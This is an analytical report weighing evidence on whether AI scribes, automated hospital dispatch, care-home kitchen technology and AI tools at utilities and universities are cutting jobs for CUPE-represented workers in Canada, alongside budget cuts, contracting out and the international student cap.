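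Newfoundland and Labrador's health authority, NL Health Services, told doctors in *CorCare for physicians and providers* (2026) that it was phasing out full dictation with transcription. The change was part of a move to a single electronic records system for the province, due to start on 25 April 2026. Doctors could use an AI scribe called Dragon Copilot or a newer version of the Dragon dictation software, or write their own notes with shortcuts built into the records system. The authority's general explanation was that it was replacing outdated systems.

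The workers' union, the Newfoundland and Labrador Association of Public and Private Employees (NAPE), blamed AI. VOCM, a radio station in the province, reported that the change affected about 80 positions. The union's contract rules out layoffs, so the authority planned to move the workers to other jobs. They would have 48 hours to choose from a list of jobs that was not yet available. NAPE's president, Jerry Earle, said one woman who worked from home in a rural area might now have to buy a second car and drive 90 km to a health facility. Lewis, in *NAPE says work of about 80 medical transcriptionists being replaced with AI*, gave the same figure and reported that the union was also concerned about a lack of consultation.

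It is fair to call AI the main cause, with some qualification. The AI scribe was optional and doctors could type instead, so how much of the transcriptionists' work went to software depends on which option the doctors chose. The new records system also seems to have been a separate cause, as it was in Vermont.

| Employer | Date | Transcription jobs affected | What was to replace them | Expected result for workers |
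|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Ottawa Hospital | About 2012 | About 50 | Dictation software | Layoff notices, with a chance of reassignment |
| Lower Mainland health authorities, BC | Apparently 2012 | More than 130 | An outside contractor | Jobs at risk |
| NL Health Services | 2026 | About 80 | AI scribe, dictation software or doctors' own typing | Reassignment without layoffs |

The table's figures add up to about 260 jobs, but only the 80 in Newfoundland and Labrador could have been lost to recent AI. The Ottawa Hospital later became the first hospital in Canada to try DAX Copilot, Microsoft's AI scribe, which it announced in April 2024 (The Ottawa Hospital, 2024). But by then it had been replacing transcriptionists with dictation software for about twelve years.

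The Newfoundland and Labrador case makes CUPE's claim to the Senate more plausible, and it closely resembles what Sarah Ryan told senators about jobs that end while the workers remain employed. The evidence doesn't settle whether the claim was right, because the documented loss among CUPE's own members is old and the recent one involves another union. CUPE may well have unpublished reports of newer cuts from its locals.

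### The job market for transcriptionists

Job Bank, the federal government's employment website, reported a labour shortage for 2022–2024 in *Job prospects Medical Transcriptionist in the Toronto Region*. A year later, its *Job prospects Medical Transcriptionist near Toronto (ON)* reported a surplus for 2023–2025. The periods overlap by two years, so either conditions changed quickly or the estimates are rough. Both assessments cover a group that includes court reporters, and neither shows that AI caused the change.

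According to Job Bank's *Job prospects Medical Transcriptionist in Nova Scotia*, 92% of the same group in Nova Scotia are women and 40% are self-employed, compared with 11% of all workers. A self-employed transcriptionist can lose a hospital's work without receiving a layoff notice or appearing in a union's records, so counts like those in the table would miss these losses.

Some employers are still hiring medical transcriptionists. Vitalité Health Network in New Brunswick made an AI scribe available to 130 family physicians and nurse practitioners in 2025, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *N.B. health network adopts AI tool* (2025). In August 2026, Job Bank's *Jobs Medical Transcriptionist in the Campbellton–Miramichi Region* listed a Vitalité vacancy for a medical transcriptionist in Bathurst. One vacancy is little evidence of the overall trend, but it shows that an employer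 can give AI scribes to its family doctors and still need someone to type or correct other reports.

### Public programs that pay for AI scribes

Governments have promoted AI scribes mainly as a way to reduce doctors' paperwork. Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded non-profit for digital health, runs the largest program. It launched the program in June 2025, offering up to 10,000 free one-year licences to primary care clinicians (Canada Health Infoway, 2025). By February 2026, 12,019 clinicians had enrolled and more than 7,400 were using a scribe at least ten times a month. Monthly visits with a scribe rose from about 244,000 to 1.22 million.

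Infoway also paid for 80 licences in the Northwest Territories, where the health department told reporters that paperwork was taking time away from patients and contributing to burnout. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reported that patients there have to consent in writing. Ontario's health ministry started and partly funded a program, and a provincial purchasing agency approved 20 vendors.

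These subsidies may not last. The national program pays for only one year, and the College of Family Physicians of Canada's *Leveraging AI Scribes to Support Family Doctors* puts the price of an annual licence at $800 to $2,028. In British Columbia, which ran a provincial trial, Island Health now offers its medical staff discounted subscriptions at their own expense. The number of doctors who pay for the software after the free period will be better evidence of its value than the enrolment figures.

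### How much time doctors save

For Infoway's evaluation, researchers at Women's College Hospital in Toronto followed the clinicians in its program. Canada Health Infoway (2026) reported that after six months, clinicians were saving an average of 1.11 hours a week during working hours and nearly one hour after hours. These are the clinicians' own estimates, and those who liked the software may have been more likely to answer the survey. The share of notes finished on the same day rose from 55.9% to nearly 75%.

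Randomized trials give stronger evidence because chance decides who gets the software. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 American physicians in 14 specialties to DAX Copilot, Nabla or no scribe. Compared with physicians who had no scribe, those using Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes, while those using DAX Copilot saw no significant change. Both groups of users reported a lower workload, so the software may make writing notes less tiring even when it saves little time. The trial took place at one academic medical centre and, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, was short.

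A second trial introduced the software to groups of clinicians at different times. It found that the software saved 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day with no loss of note quality, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

Rotenstein and colleagues compared changes in documentation time among 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, 1,809 of whom had adopted an AI scribe. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation for every eight scheduled hours. The clinicians chose whether to use the software, so adopters may have differed from the others in ways the comparison did not account for. Rebecca Mishuris, one of the researchers, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation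 time* that such modest savings probably could not fully explain changes in burnout.

The reported reductions in burnout are larger. Among 263 clinicians in six American health systems, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe, according to *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*. The study compared clinicians before and after they used the scribe, and enthusiasm for a new tool could still affect their answers after only a month.

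Infoway's figure works out to about 25 minutes a day over a five-day week, close to the 16 and 22 minutes in the American studies, which makes the self-reports more credible. The evidence is still weak overall. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, rated the certainty of the time savings as low, and its combined estimate was compatible with no saving.

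It is also unclear whether patients get more appointments. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that documentation took up 36.3% of simulated primary care visits without a scribe and 11.2% with one, but the visits were not significantly shorter. In *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026) argue that time saved is not the same as better access to care.

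These figures all measure clinicians' time, so they can't show how many hours of transcription the software replaced. It replaced no transcription where doctors had been typing their own notes.

### Errors in AI scribes' notes

Most errors in dictation software are misrecognized words. An AI scribe also has to select what matters from a conversation, so it can leave out a symptom, attribute a remark to the wrong person or add something nobody said, which is known as a hallucination.

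Ontario's auditor general found all these problems except misattribution in the records of the province's own purchasing process. Each vendor had received the same two recordings of simulated medical visits, and medical professionals had then evaluated the notes. All 20 approved products made errors. Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) gives these results:

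| Error | Products, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Invented information or treatment suggestions | 9 |
| Missed key mental health details in at least one test | 17 |
| Missed such details wholly or partly in both tests | 6 |

Some of the invented statements could have affected care, such as one that the doctor had found no masses, although nobody in the recording had discussed masses.

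Note accuracy counted for only 4% of a vendor's score, compared with 30% for the vendor's presence in Ontario. Accuracy had no minimum mark, so a vendor could have scored zero on it and still been approved.

Two recordings are far too few to establish how often each product makes mistakes. The vendors also produced their notes offline, so they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result, and ordinary performance could have been worse. But the products have probably improved since the tests. Canadian Healthcare Technology reported that Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, objected that the tests were several years old and that newer systems were better. The province's purchasing arrangement took effect in April 2025, so the tests were at least a year old when the auditor published the results in May 2026.

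Other tests also found errors, though less alarming ones. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and rated every product's notes good or excellent, but all six left out information. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes. The study found that 1.47% were hallucinations and that 44% of those could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. At that rate, ten notes of 30 sentences each would contain four or five hallucinated sentences, about two of which could affect diagnosis or treatment.

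A review of charts from some Ontario practices in Infoway's program found that the completeness of notes rose slightly with a scribe, from 92.9% to 95.5%. Doctors also leave things out, especially when they write notes hours later, so a scribe's draft can improve on a tired doctor's note without being perfect. But a more complete note can still contain a false statement.

The accuracy of the notes therefore depends largely on the doctor's review. Canadian physicians told Glauser, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, that the notes were accurate once a physician had checked them. Pettigrew and Longhurst reply that review does not guarantee accuracy. Ontario's guidelines told doctors to review the notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. The auditor recommended adding this step.

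The critics have a point about checking, because a transcriptionist corrects a draft against a recording, while a doctor at the end of a clinic may be checking a fluent note against memory. The increase in same-day notes should help because the doctor's memory is fresher, but a plausible invented sentence is still harder to notice than a garbled one.

### The employers' case and the unions'

The Ottawa Hospital began its trial of DAX Copilot in 2024, hoping to give more patients access to care and reduce burnout among physicians. These goals are a stronger argument for the software than saving money on transcription, particularly where doctors are scarce and spend their evenings on paperwork. The argument applies best to doctors who type their own notes. Doctors who already have a transcriptionist gain less, and may lose time if they have to check the software's notes themselves.

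Employers still have a strong financial reason to end transcription. Alberta Health Services lists pay of $27.89 to $33.92 an hour for transcriptionists. At those rates, the most expensive licence in the family physicians' price range costs about as much as 60 to 73 hours of a transcriptionist's wages. A hospital would also pay for installation, training and the time doctors spend checking the output, but the difference is large enough that many hospitals would probably switch even if the software made somewhat more errors.

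The unions argue that transcription is skilled work and that employers underestimate what they lose without it. CUPE pointed to a 2011 study in which radiology reports made with speech recognition were eight times as likely to contain errors as conventionally transcribed ones. The study is too old to be strong evidence against current software. The complaint about consultation is more persuasive. Chris Skinner, a doctor at The Ottawa Hospital, learned of the change from a Christmas card in which the transcriptionists wrote that their services were ending and enclosed an instruction booklet for the software.

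The hospital let existing physicians keep a transcriptionist if they paid for one themselves, but new physicians had to use the software. CUPE also objected to this arrangement, because the transcriptionists would have become contract workers. An employer could instead keep some transcriptionists on staff to check AI scribes' drafts, as Alberta does with dictation. Doctors would then get more of the time the software is supposed to save, but patients would have to let another person hear the recording of their visit, and checking drafts would still employ far fewer people than typing did.

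## Automated scheduling in hospital dispatch and long-term-care food services

CUPE's other two examples, hospital dispatchers and food-service workers in long-term care, are the hardest to check. Software can do most of a dispatcher's work, but much less of a care-home kitchen worker's. There seems to be no published Canadian case of a named system eliminating a job in either occupation, and much of the software involved may not be AI.

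### What dispatchers do

CUPE's phrase "dispatch workers in hospitals" could cover several jobs. Many dispatchers assign porters, the staff who move patients, specimens and equipment around the building. Others send cleaners to empty beds or arrange transfers to other hospitals.

At St. Paul's Hospital in Vancouver, the radiology department's dispatcher used to look for a free porter and hand them a paper slip describing the job. After each job, the porter had to walk back to radiology so the dispatcher could see who was available. Chen, Gerschman and colleagues (2005), in *Designing an Efficient Hospital Porter System*, found that other departments mostly contacted porters directly, without a dispatcher.

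*Real-Time Management of Intra-Hospital Patient Transport Requests* (Ton, da Silva and colleagues, 2023) describes a Quebec hospital that handles around 1,000 transport requests every weekday. If a dispatcher spent 90 seconds on each, that would be 25 hours of work, or about three eight-hour shifts. If nurses entered the requests on a computer, software chose the porters, and only 100 requests a day needed a person's attention, for three minutes each, the work would fall to five hours, which a supervisor might be able to absorb.

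### How automated dispatch works

Niagara Health's *Future State* (2024) describes a planned system for five acute-care hospitals in Ontario and one other hospital. A nurse selects the patient on a screen, requests transport and fills in the details. If the patient is moving to another bed, the nurse can have the system hold the request until that bed is free.

The system adds the job to a list, uses what the plan calls an "auto assign algorithm" to pick a porter, and alerts the porter's mobile device. If that porter can't take the job, the system offers it to the next porter. Porters press a button when they start and finish, so the system can track who is free without anyone returning to an office. It can also estimate each porter's location from their last destination.

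If there is a delay, the porter enters a reason and an estimated time, and the job goes back into the queue. A porter who has to abandon a job partway through can call a supervisor. The plan doesn't mention dispatchers, but it doesn't cover staffing, so it is not evidence that Niagara Health cut any.

Other Canadian employers have automated parts of the same work. Alberta has a web app for booking and tracking patient transfers between facilities, and it connects to the ambulance dispatch system, according to Alberta Health Services' *I/Request User Guide* (2024). At Sunnybrook, a Toronto hospital, porters now receive jobs on mobile devices. These replaced pagers and an automated phone system, according to the supplier's case study, Altera Digital Health's *Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre improves transport efficiency*, so some of the dispatching was probably already automated before the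 change.

### Choosing the porter

The nearest porter is not always the best choice. Suppose two porters are free and two calls are waiting, with these walking times in minutes:

| | Call 1 | Call 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Porter A | 2 | 3 |
| Porter B | 3 | 8 |

A dispatcher who deals with call 1 first and sends the nearest porter will send porter A. That leaves B with an eight-minute walk to call 2, for a total of 10 minutes. Sending B to call 1 and A to call 2 cuts the total to six minutes. The first patient waits one minute longer and the second waits five minutes less.

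There are about 21 trillion ways to pair 16 porters with 16 calls, so practical software looks for a good schedule without checking every possibility. The best method that Ton and colleagues tested starts with a workable schedule and tries moving or swapping requests between porters. It keeps the changes that most reduce lateness, with extra weight on urgent requests, and stops when no change helps. It repeats the process whenever a new request arrives.

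They compared the new method with a simulation of the hospital's existing practice, which gave the next available porter the most urgent request, or the oldest if several were equally urgent. The new method cut each porter's walking between jobs from 203 minutes a day to 138. For 16 porters, that saves about 17 hours a day, or slightly more than two shifts. The new method performed better with 14 porters than the old one did with 16.

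The test was a simulation that used realistic requests based on the hospital's records. It assumed that trips always took the expected time, so the hospital might save less in practice. The saving would be in porters, who are not on CUPE's list.

Much simpler software could replace a dispatcher. BedWatch, a commercial system, lets porters claim jobs from a shared list on their phones, so the software doesn't have to choose a porter. Its maker says it works "with or without an on-site dispatcher".

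Some dispatch work is harder to automate, such as deciding what to do when two urgent patients need the same porter or a nurse disputes a delay. BC Children's Hospital in Vancouver gives such duties to a working supervisor. PHSA's job posting *Coordinator Porting Services, Central Portering* lists duties that include monitoring and adjusting transport requests, training staff and sometimes moving patients. A hospital that automated routine assignments could combine the dispatcher's remaining duties with a job like this.

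### What software can do in a care-home kitchen

Food-service workers in long-term care take residents' orders, plan quantities, and prepare and deliver meals. Mike Sampson, one of five or six staff who cook for 30 residents at one home, told Acadia News that the job also involves getting textures right for people who have had strokes and avoiding gluten for people with celiac disease. Residents sometimes ask Sampson for a favourite dessert.

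Several technologies can take over parts of this work:

| Technology | Task it reduces or removes | What staff still do |
|---|---|---|
| Digital ordering | Writing down orders and adding them up | Help residents who can't use a screen or explain what they want |
| Demand forecasting | Estimating how many portions to cook | Cook, and adjust for new or sick residents |
| Diet checking | Comparing each order with a list of allergies and restrictions | Keep the list current and check the actual plate |
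| Centralized kitchen | Cooking from scratch at each home | Reheat, plate and serve |
| Delivery robot | Pushing carts and carrying trays | Load the robot, serve residents and clear tables |

Forecasting can be simple. If residents ordered 70, 74, 66 and 70 portions of chicken the last four times it was on the menu, the average is 70, and the kitchen might cook a few extra. A more advanced program could also learn how orders vary with the season or the other dish on offer. Either method would probably save more food than labour, because cooking 70 portions takes almost as long as cooking 75.

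Digital ordering saves staff time, but not necessarily enough to eliminate a job. In a home with 30 residents, saving two minutes per resident a day would free up one hour. The employer might shorten someone's shift, which would reduce that worker's pay without appearing as a job loss. In a home with 240 residents, the same saving per resident would free up eight hours, a full shift.

An old dispute at The Ottawa Hospital also suggests that computerization can change a food-service job without ending it. *Arbitrator rejects job classification grievance*, a summary by the law firm Emond Harnden, reports that an arbitrator found the diet technician's job essentially the same after the introduction of computers and cold plating, in which staff put food on plates before heating it. The ruling concerned the technicians' duties, not how many of them the hospital employed.

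Centralized kitchens probably threaten the most jobs, because one large kitchen can cook for several long-term-care homes with fewer workers than separate kitchens would need. They don't require AI. If an outside company runs the kitchen, the homes have also contracted out the work.

The Canadian Society of Nutrition Management (CSNM) describes robots that take carts of food from the kitchen to the dining room, though it considers robots that prepare food more promising. Shaw Local (2022) reported that a robot called Rosie carried meals out of the kitchen at a home in Ottawa, Illinois, but couldn't go right up to the tables, so staff still had to serve the meals.

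Northwood, a Canadian care organization, has used robots costing $8,000 to $12,000 each to help residents feed themselves, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2025). The robots might reduce work for care staff who help residents eat, but they don't do kitchen work.

### Whether this software is AI

In its guide for members, CUPE defines AI as machine-based systems that use data and programming code "to complete a task or solve a problem". That definition would cover automated dispatch, but also an ordinary payroll program. In the same guide, CUPE distinguishes AI from earlier machines that people programmed for specific tasks, and says that some AI systems can learn and adapt.

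A narrower definition of AI includes only software that learns patterns from data. It excludes a program that sends the oldest urgent request to the next free porter, or one that blocks a wheat dish for a resident with celiac disease. A tool at Unity Health Toronto (2024), a hospital network, comes closer to meeting the definition because it uses past absences to predict how many relief nurses and other staff the hospitals will need.

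The method Ton and colleagues tested falls between the two categories because it doesn't learn from experience, but AI textbooks have long included this kind of search. Niagara Health doesn't explain in its plan how its algorithm chooses porters, so the algorithm could belong in either category.

Hospitals could buy automated dispatch software long before the recent advances in AI. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2005 that several products used a "pre-programmed methodology" to assign porters. They recommended that St. Paul's investigate one, and noted that porters were worried about job security. If such a system replaced a dispatcher in 2025, automation would have eliminated the job, but the case would be little evidence of whether newer AI is eliminating jobs.

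More advanced software also doesn't necessarily replace more people. HealthXchange, a health website in Singapore, describes a predictive AI model that uses each porter's location and workload to shortlist the most suitable porters for a job. Human controllers still use the system. Niagara Health's plan has no controllers, even though its software may be simpler.

The distinction makes little difference to a person who loses a job, but it matters more for the law, since CUPE wants legislation requiring employers to retrain workers who lose their jobs "due to AI". An employer could try to avoid that duty by arguing that its dispatch software only follows fixed rules. A rule covering any new technology would prevent that argument. In August 2026, an arbitration board rejected a union's request that Ontario hospitals give notice whenever they expected to use AI. The board considered the existing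 language on technological change broad enough, Canadian HR Reporter reported.

### Budget cuts and contracting out

Unions usually attribute job cuts at Canadian hospitals and care homes to causes other than automation. St. Joseph's Healthcare Hamilton eliminated more than 60 positions, some of them clerical and administrative, and CUPE blamed provincial underfunding. CUPE's *Health care workers rally outside Ottawa long-term care home* gives the same explanation for job cuts at that home.

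CUPE's *Underfunded hospitals + Artificial Intelligence = clerical jobs under threat* (2026) is a leaflet for non-union staff at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto. It argues that funding cuts are leading hospitals to consider replacing clerical workers with AI. SickKids had a $124 million deficit and was already using AI, but the leaflet doesn't identify any job that AI had eliminated.

The argument is plausible because a deficit gives a hospital a reason to cut dispatchers, and software lets porters keep working without them. But a hospital without the software might still have cut its dispatchers and left nurses to page porters themselves, as most departments at St. Paul's did.

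Unity Health Toronto builds its own staffing software, but a news report on its job cuts doesn't connect them to software. In the report, republished by the Ontario Health Coalition, CUPE leader Michael Hurley said the network had told him it was cutting 750 jobs. He said the positions were vacant and blamed the province's handling of health care.

In food services, job losses from contracting out are much better documented than job losses from AI. An older Daily Hive article reported that 240 workers, including dietary workers, received layoff notices at Laurel Place, a care home in Surrey, British Columbia, because their employer was contracting out all their positions. The Hospital Employees' Union told My Tri-Port Now that health authorities in the province had fired thousands of workers when they contracted out services after a 2002 law weakened job security.

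British Columbia later brought hospital food-service workers back into the public system, according to the B.C. government. Contracting out therefore explains many past job losses there, but an investigator would need to check each recent loss separately.

### Records that would settle the question

The best evidence would be a layoff notice, or a notice eliminating a position, that named the new system. A dated purchase contract and staffing figures from before and after the change would also help, especially if the number of porter requests or residents stayed about the same.

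If dispatchers at Ontario hospitals lost their jobs, CUPE should have some of these records. CUPE 7811 (2023), a local's job security handbook, explains that a hospital must notify the union when it eliminates a position or lays someone off for at least 13 weeks. The SickKids leaflet adds that the hospital must tell the union as soon as it knows that new software or AI may cause job losses.

The union can also get the figures behind a decision. In a settlement published by the Ontario Ministry of Labour (2025), a hospital that had issued a notice of elimination agreed that its contract required it to disclose "all pertinent staffing and financial information". This information could show whether managers expected software to produce the savings or had simply been told to reduce spending.

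GLRC's *What does the economy of tomorrow require from labour today?* (2026), from a labour research centre at York University, draws on interviews with 27 workers and organizers in Ontario's public services. In health care, it reports concerns about monitoring, automated calls to fill shifts, and heavier workloads, but no lost jobs in dispatch or food services. It does record that automation eliminated the guard's role on a Toronto subway line, so the researchers were interested in job losses of this kind. Still, 27 people in several sectors are too few to rule out losses elsewhere.

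CUPE has also asked its members to fill out a survey on where their employers use AI and how it affects their jobs. For care homes, the most useful answers would include kitchen staff's paid hours. CUPE represents about 35,000 long-term-care workers in Ontario, including dietary aides and food-service workers, so it could compare those hours between homes that installed digital ordering and homes that didn't.

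## AI and job cuts in energy, universities and colleges

The Western Standard went further than CUPE's brief by reporting AI layoffs in energy and post-secondary education. The report could still be right, but there is little evidence for it in energy. Universities and colleges have cut jobs, but they were losing revenue from international students and governments in the same years that they adopted AI.

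### Energy workers in CUPE

CUPE has almost 40,000 members in the energy sector, according to its profile of the sector (its general page about sectors gives 45,000). About 20,000 are in Ontario, mostly in the Power Workers' Union, which is also CUPE Local 1000. Another 17,000 are in Quebec, mostly at Hydro-Québec, the provincially owned utility. Manitoba has 800 and Alberta 600. In an older profile, CUPE (2018) listed ENMAX in Calgary, Toronto Hydro and Ontario Power Generation among the members' employers.

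CUPE's members in the energy sector include power line workers, atomic energy workers, clerks, billing agents and call-centre staff. The office jobs are probably more exposed to AI. Electricity Human Resources Canada, the industry's workforce research body, surveyed employers for its study *Powering Intelligence* (2025). The employers expected AI to have the largest effects in IT and data analysis, customer service and administration. A union representative told the researchers that AI was unlikely to replace lineworkers, heavy-duty mechanics or wind turbine technicians in the next three to five years, because their work requires physical presence and specialized training.

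### How utilities use AI

Customer service is one of the most common uses of AI. ENMAX gives its customer-care agents a tool called LORE that searches the company's documentation to answer their questions. According to ENMAX's *LORE People and Process Award* (2026), the average search now takes under seven seconds instead of several minutes.

If an agent looks something up 15 times a day and saves three minutes each time, the tool frees 45 minutes of the agent's day. In a call centre with 100 agents, that is 75 hours a day, or ten shifts of seven and a half hours. ENMAX says its teams can spend the time on customers' needs. The company could also leave a few vacancies unfilled without customers noticing. Its announcement gives no staffing figures.

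Agents who answer customers' calls are at more risk of losing their jobs when customers stop calling. Alectra, an Ontario utility, has steered callers towards online forms, including an automated one for ending their service. DISTRIBUTECH's *Leveraging AI for Enhanced Efficiency and Customer Satisfaction* reports that submissions of this form were 758% higher in April 2025 than a year earlier. The percentage alone doesn't show how much work agents lost, because submissions could have risen from 100 to 858 or from 10,000 to 85,800. An online form also doesn't necessarily need AI.

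Newfoundland Power's website has a generative AI assistant that answers questions about accounts and outages at any hour, according to Electricity Canada's *Powering Service Innovation* (2025). CUPE lists no energy members in that province, so any job losses there would probably affect another union's members or non-union staff.

AI may also help prevent outages. Hydro-Québec and researchers at the Université du Québec à Montréal scan trees near power lines with lidar, which uses laser pulses to map them in three dimensions. Software compares the trees before and after a storm to learn which branches tend to break, then predicts which are likely to break next. Technicians can cut those branches and leave the rest. The Weather Network's *Hydro-Québec using AI to reduce power outages caused by trees* described the project as still in research and development. If it works, crews would still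 cut the branches but might spend less time on each tree.

Hydro-Québec already uses image recognition to check buried cables for hot spots before anyone works on them. Hot spots are signs of failing insulation, which could electrocute a worker. Staff take infrared pictures through manholes with cameras mounted on poles, and software flags any hot spots. Specialists called thermographers used to interpret the pictures.

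In The Safety Mag's *Hydro-Québec turns to drones, AI and robots to keep workers safe*, Christian Bélanger, who heads Hydro-Québec's research centre, said its image-recognition system now made no mistakes. That is hard to believe of any such system, and he cited no test results. He also said that drones inspect joints on high-voltage lines 8 to 10 times faster than workers who climb to them. Much of that time is saved because workers no longer have to climb, whether or not the drones use AI. The utility did not have enough workers for everything it wanted to do, so it could use the saved hours for other work.

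### Evidence of job cuts at utilities

Electricity Human Resources Canada makes one statement that sounds like a report of job losses to AI, which is that analysts of aerial images "now replace traditional line-clearance crews". Its study later says the analysts replace manual inspections, which is more plausible because image analysts can't do the crews' tree cutting. It gives no number of jobs for either claim.

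The same study states that AI is not eliminating jobs in the electricity sector. This is probably too confident, because the study relies heavily on employers and other industry informants, and employers may not count an unfilled vacancy as a lost job. Of 52 employers asked about their goals for AI, 88% named workforce productivity and fewer than half named cost savings, which is mild evidence against planned cuts. But a more productive utility can do the same work with fewer people, whatever its original goal.

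The electricity sector doesn't seem to be shrinking. CUPE put direct employment at about 81,000 in 2018 and now puts it at more than 110,000, although the two figures may come from different counts. It also cites projections that Canadian demand for electricity will grow by 26% to 85% between 2023 and 2050. A growing utility could still cut call centre jobs while hiring line workers, so these totals are weak evidence about office jobs.

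CUPE describes AI-related job loss in energy as a risk, and its profile of the sector does not report any losses so far. In May 2026, CUPE 998, the union's local at Manitoba Hydro, raised questions in *AI in the Workplace* (2026) about job security, workload and fairness, and asked for transparency and proper consultation. *Powering AI* (McLaren, 2026), which summarizes the project behind the electricity workforce study, also lists job automation as a risk.

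Contracting out is a more concrete dispute. Two Hydro-Québec locals, representing technologists and trades workers, were on strike when CUPE wrote its energy profile, and wanted limits on contracting out as well as better pay. In its undated *Hydro-Québec contracts out customer service to a private company in Ontario*, CUPE did not mention AI but objected to the utility sending customer-service work to an outside company while it was introducing smart meters. The local involved had more than 2,600 office workers, over a third of them in customer relations.

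Smart meters, rather than AI, could explain lost jobs, since a meter that transmits its own readings doesn't need someone to visit it. In March 2023, an Ontario arbitrator allowed Hydro One to contract out some of its smart-metering work, and the company and the Power Workers' Union were back before him in December 2025 (Stout, 2025, *Hydro One Inc. and Power Workers' Union*).

In response to a 2024 access-to-information request, Hydro-Québec said it had tested several generative AI tools but had widely deployed only Microsoft's Copilot. Generative AI is therefore unlikely to have caused earlier office job losses there.

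AI and contracting out may become difficult to separate. Hydro-Québec's *Innovative technologies for a more reliable grid* says that either the utility's own teams or "specialized partners" may collect inspection data. The utility says its tools do not replace the expertise of its field teams but do reduce the number of field visits.

### AI on campus

CUPE represents support and academic staff at universities, colleges and student organizations. Support staff work in offices, libraries, IT, food services, cleaning and maintenance. Academic staff include teaching assistants, instructors, researchers and lab technicians. At the University of Waterloo, for example, CUPE represents graduate assistants and sessional instructors, who teach on short contracts.

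Many of these jobs take up only a few hours a week. The University of Victoria has about 1,120 support staff who fill the equivalent of 674 full-time jobs, according to its *CUPE 951 bargaining* (2026). Another group, largely teaching assistants and language instructors, has about 1,720 people who fill the equivalent of 205 full-time jobs, according to the university's *CUPE 4163 (Components 1 & 2) bargaining* (2026). On average, each person in this second group has about 12% of a full-time job. If the university cut the equivalent of 20 full-time jobs from the group, it could end about 170 people's contracts or reduce everyone's hours by about 10%. A reporter could accurately describe the first option as 20 or 170 lost jobs, and the second as none.

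CUPE says in its post-secondary profile that AI programs are doing a growing share of marking. These programs can use a marking guide to suggest a mark and comments for a student's answer, and a teaching assistant may then check them. In student services, a chatbot can answer routine questions about fees and deadlines and pass the harder ones to staff. In administration, generative AI can draft emails and summarize documents. All three uses reduce the time that workers in the occupations CUPE lists spend on a task, but none necessarily ends a job.

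CUPE says that post-secondary institutions have used automation and AI to replace custodial and groundskeeping workers with robotic cleaners. This is more specific than its October 2025 claim, a single line about job losses in the sector, but CUPE does not name an institution or say how many workers the robots replaced.

Contracting out, rather than AI, may again explain some of the job cuts. CUPE's own research found that 61% of post-secondary institutions had contracted out some or all of their custodial work, so a cleaner who is no longer on a university's payroll may still be cleaning the same building for a contractor.

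Employees also use AI on their own initiative, which is different from an employer using it to replace them. Obvia's *L'IA et le travail au Québec* (2026) describes a survey of 4,595 unionized Quebec workers in late 2025, with education among the best-represented sectors. Nearly 60% used AI at work at least occasionally, mostly for peripheral tasks, and few reported a deep change in their jobs. About 18% feared that AI would replace them. The sample was not random, and fear of replacement is not evidence of job loss. But about a quarter of respondents did not know whether AI affected them at work or whether their employer had deployed it, so workers could easily miss its role in a job cut.

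### The loss of international students

In 2024 the federal government sharply reduced the number of visas for international students. Universities and colleges had come to depend on these students' fees, which can be much higher than those for Canadians, because public funding had not kept up with the institutions' costs. CUPE says federal and provincial governments supplied 83% of universities' operating revenue in 1982 and supply less than half today.

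Unifor's *Education Sector Profile*, from another large Canadian union, gives the same explanation for recent cuts. It says institutions with many international students lost significant revenue, and lower government transfers added to the losses in some places. The institutions responded by cutting programs, laying off staff and reducing services. Both unions campaign for more public funding, so they have a reason to emphasize funding shortfalls. But CUPE also campaigns on AI, and its post-secondary profile still ties the cancelled teaching contracts to the visa changes.

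A cap on international students can take years to have its full financial effect. Suppose a college runs two-year programs with 1,000 international students in each year, all paying $15,000 a year, for $30 million in annual revenue. If a cap halves the number of new students, the college has 1,500 international students in the cap's first year and 1,000 in its second, and revenue falls by $7.5 million in each of those years. If the college bought AI software just before the second round of job cuts, the software would look responsible even if the lost fees explained every cut.

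Many of the resulting job losses would not appear in layoff figures. CUPE says employers have made up for lost tuition by cancelling contract teaching positions or not renewing them, which avoids the usual layoff rights. According to CUPE's research, more than half of faculty appointments at Canadian universities have been on contract, so an institution can cut a lot of teaching without formally laying off an instructor.

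### Separating AI from falling enrolment

A university could be cutting jobs for both reasons at once. In a hypothetical course, 300 students each submit two assignments. A teaching assistant needs 15 minutes to mark an assignment, or nine minutes with software that drafts the comments. Enrolment then falls to 240.

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| 300 students | 150 hours | 90 hours |
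| 240 students | 120 hours | 72 hours |

Marking falls from 150 hours to 72, a loss of 78 hours. If the software arrived first, it removed 60 hours and lower enrolment removed 18. If enrolment fell first, lower enrolment removed 30 hours and the software removed 48. The software is therefore responsible for between 48 and 60 hours. No single split is correct, because 12 of the hours disappeared through the combination of the two.

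An investigator could start with marking time per student. Lower enrolment alone would leave it at 30 minutes, while the software reduces it to 18. But a university short of money might also tell teaching assistants to write shorter comments, which would reduce the time without any AI. The investigator would therefore need to check similar courses that did not use the software. If marking time in those courses fell from 30 minutes to 27, the software would account for nine of the 12 minutes saved per student, or 36 hours for the 240 students.

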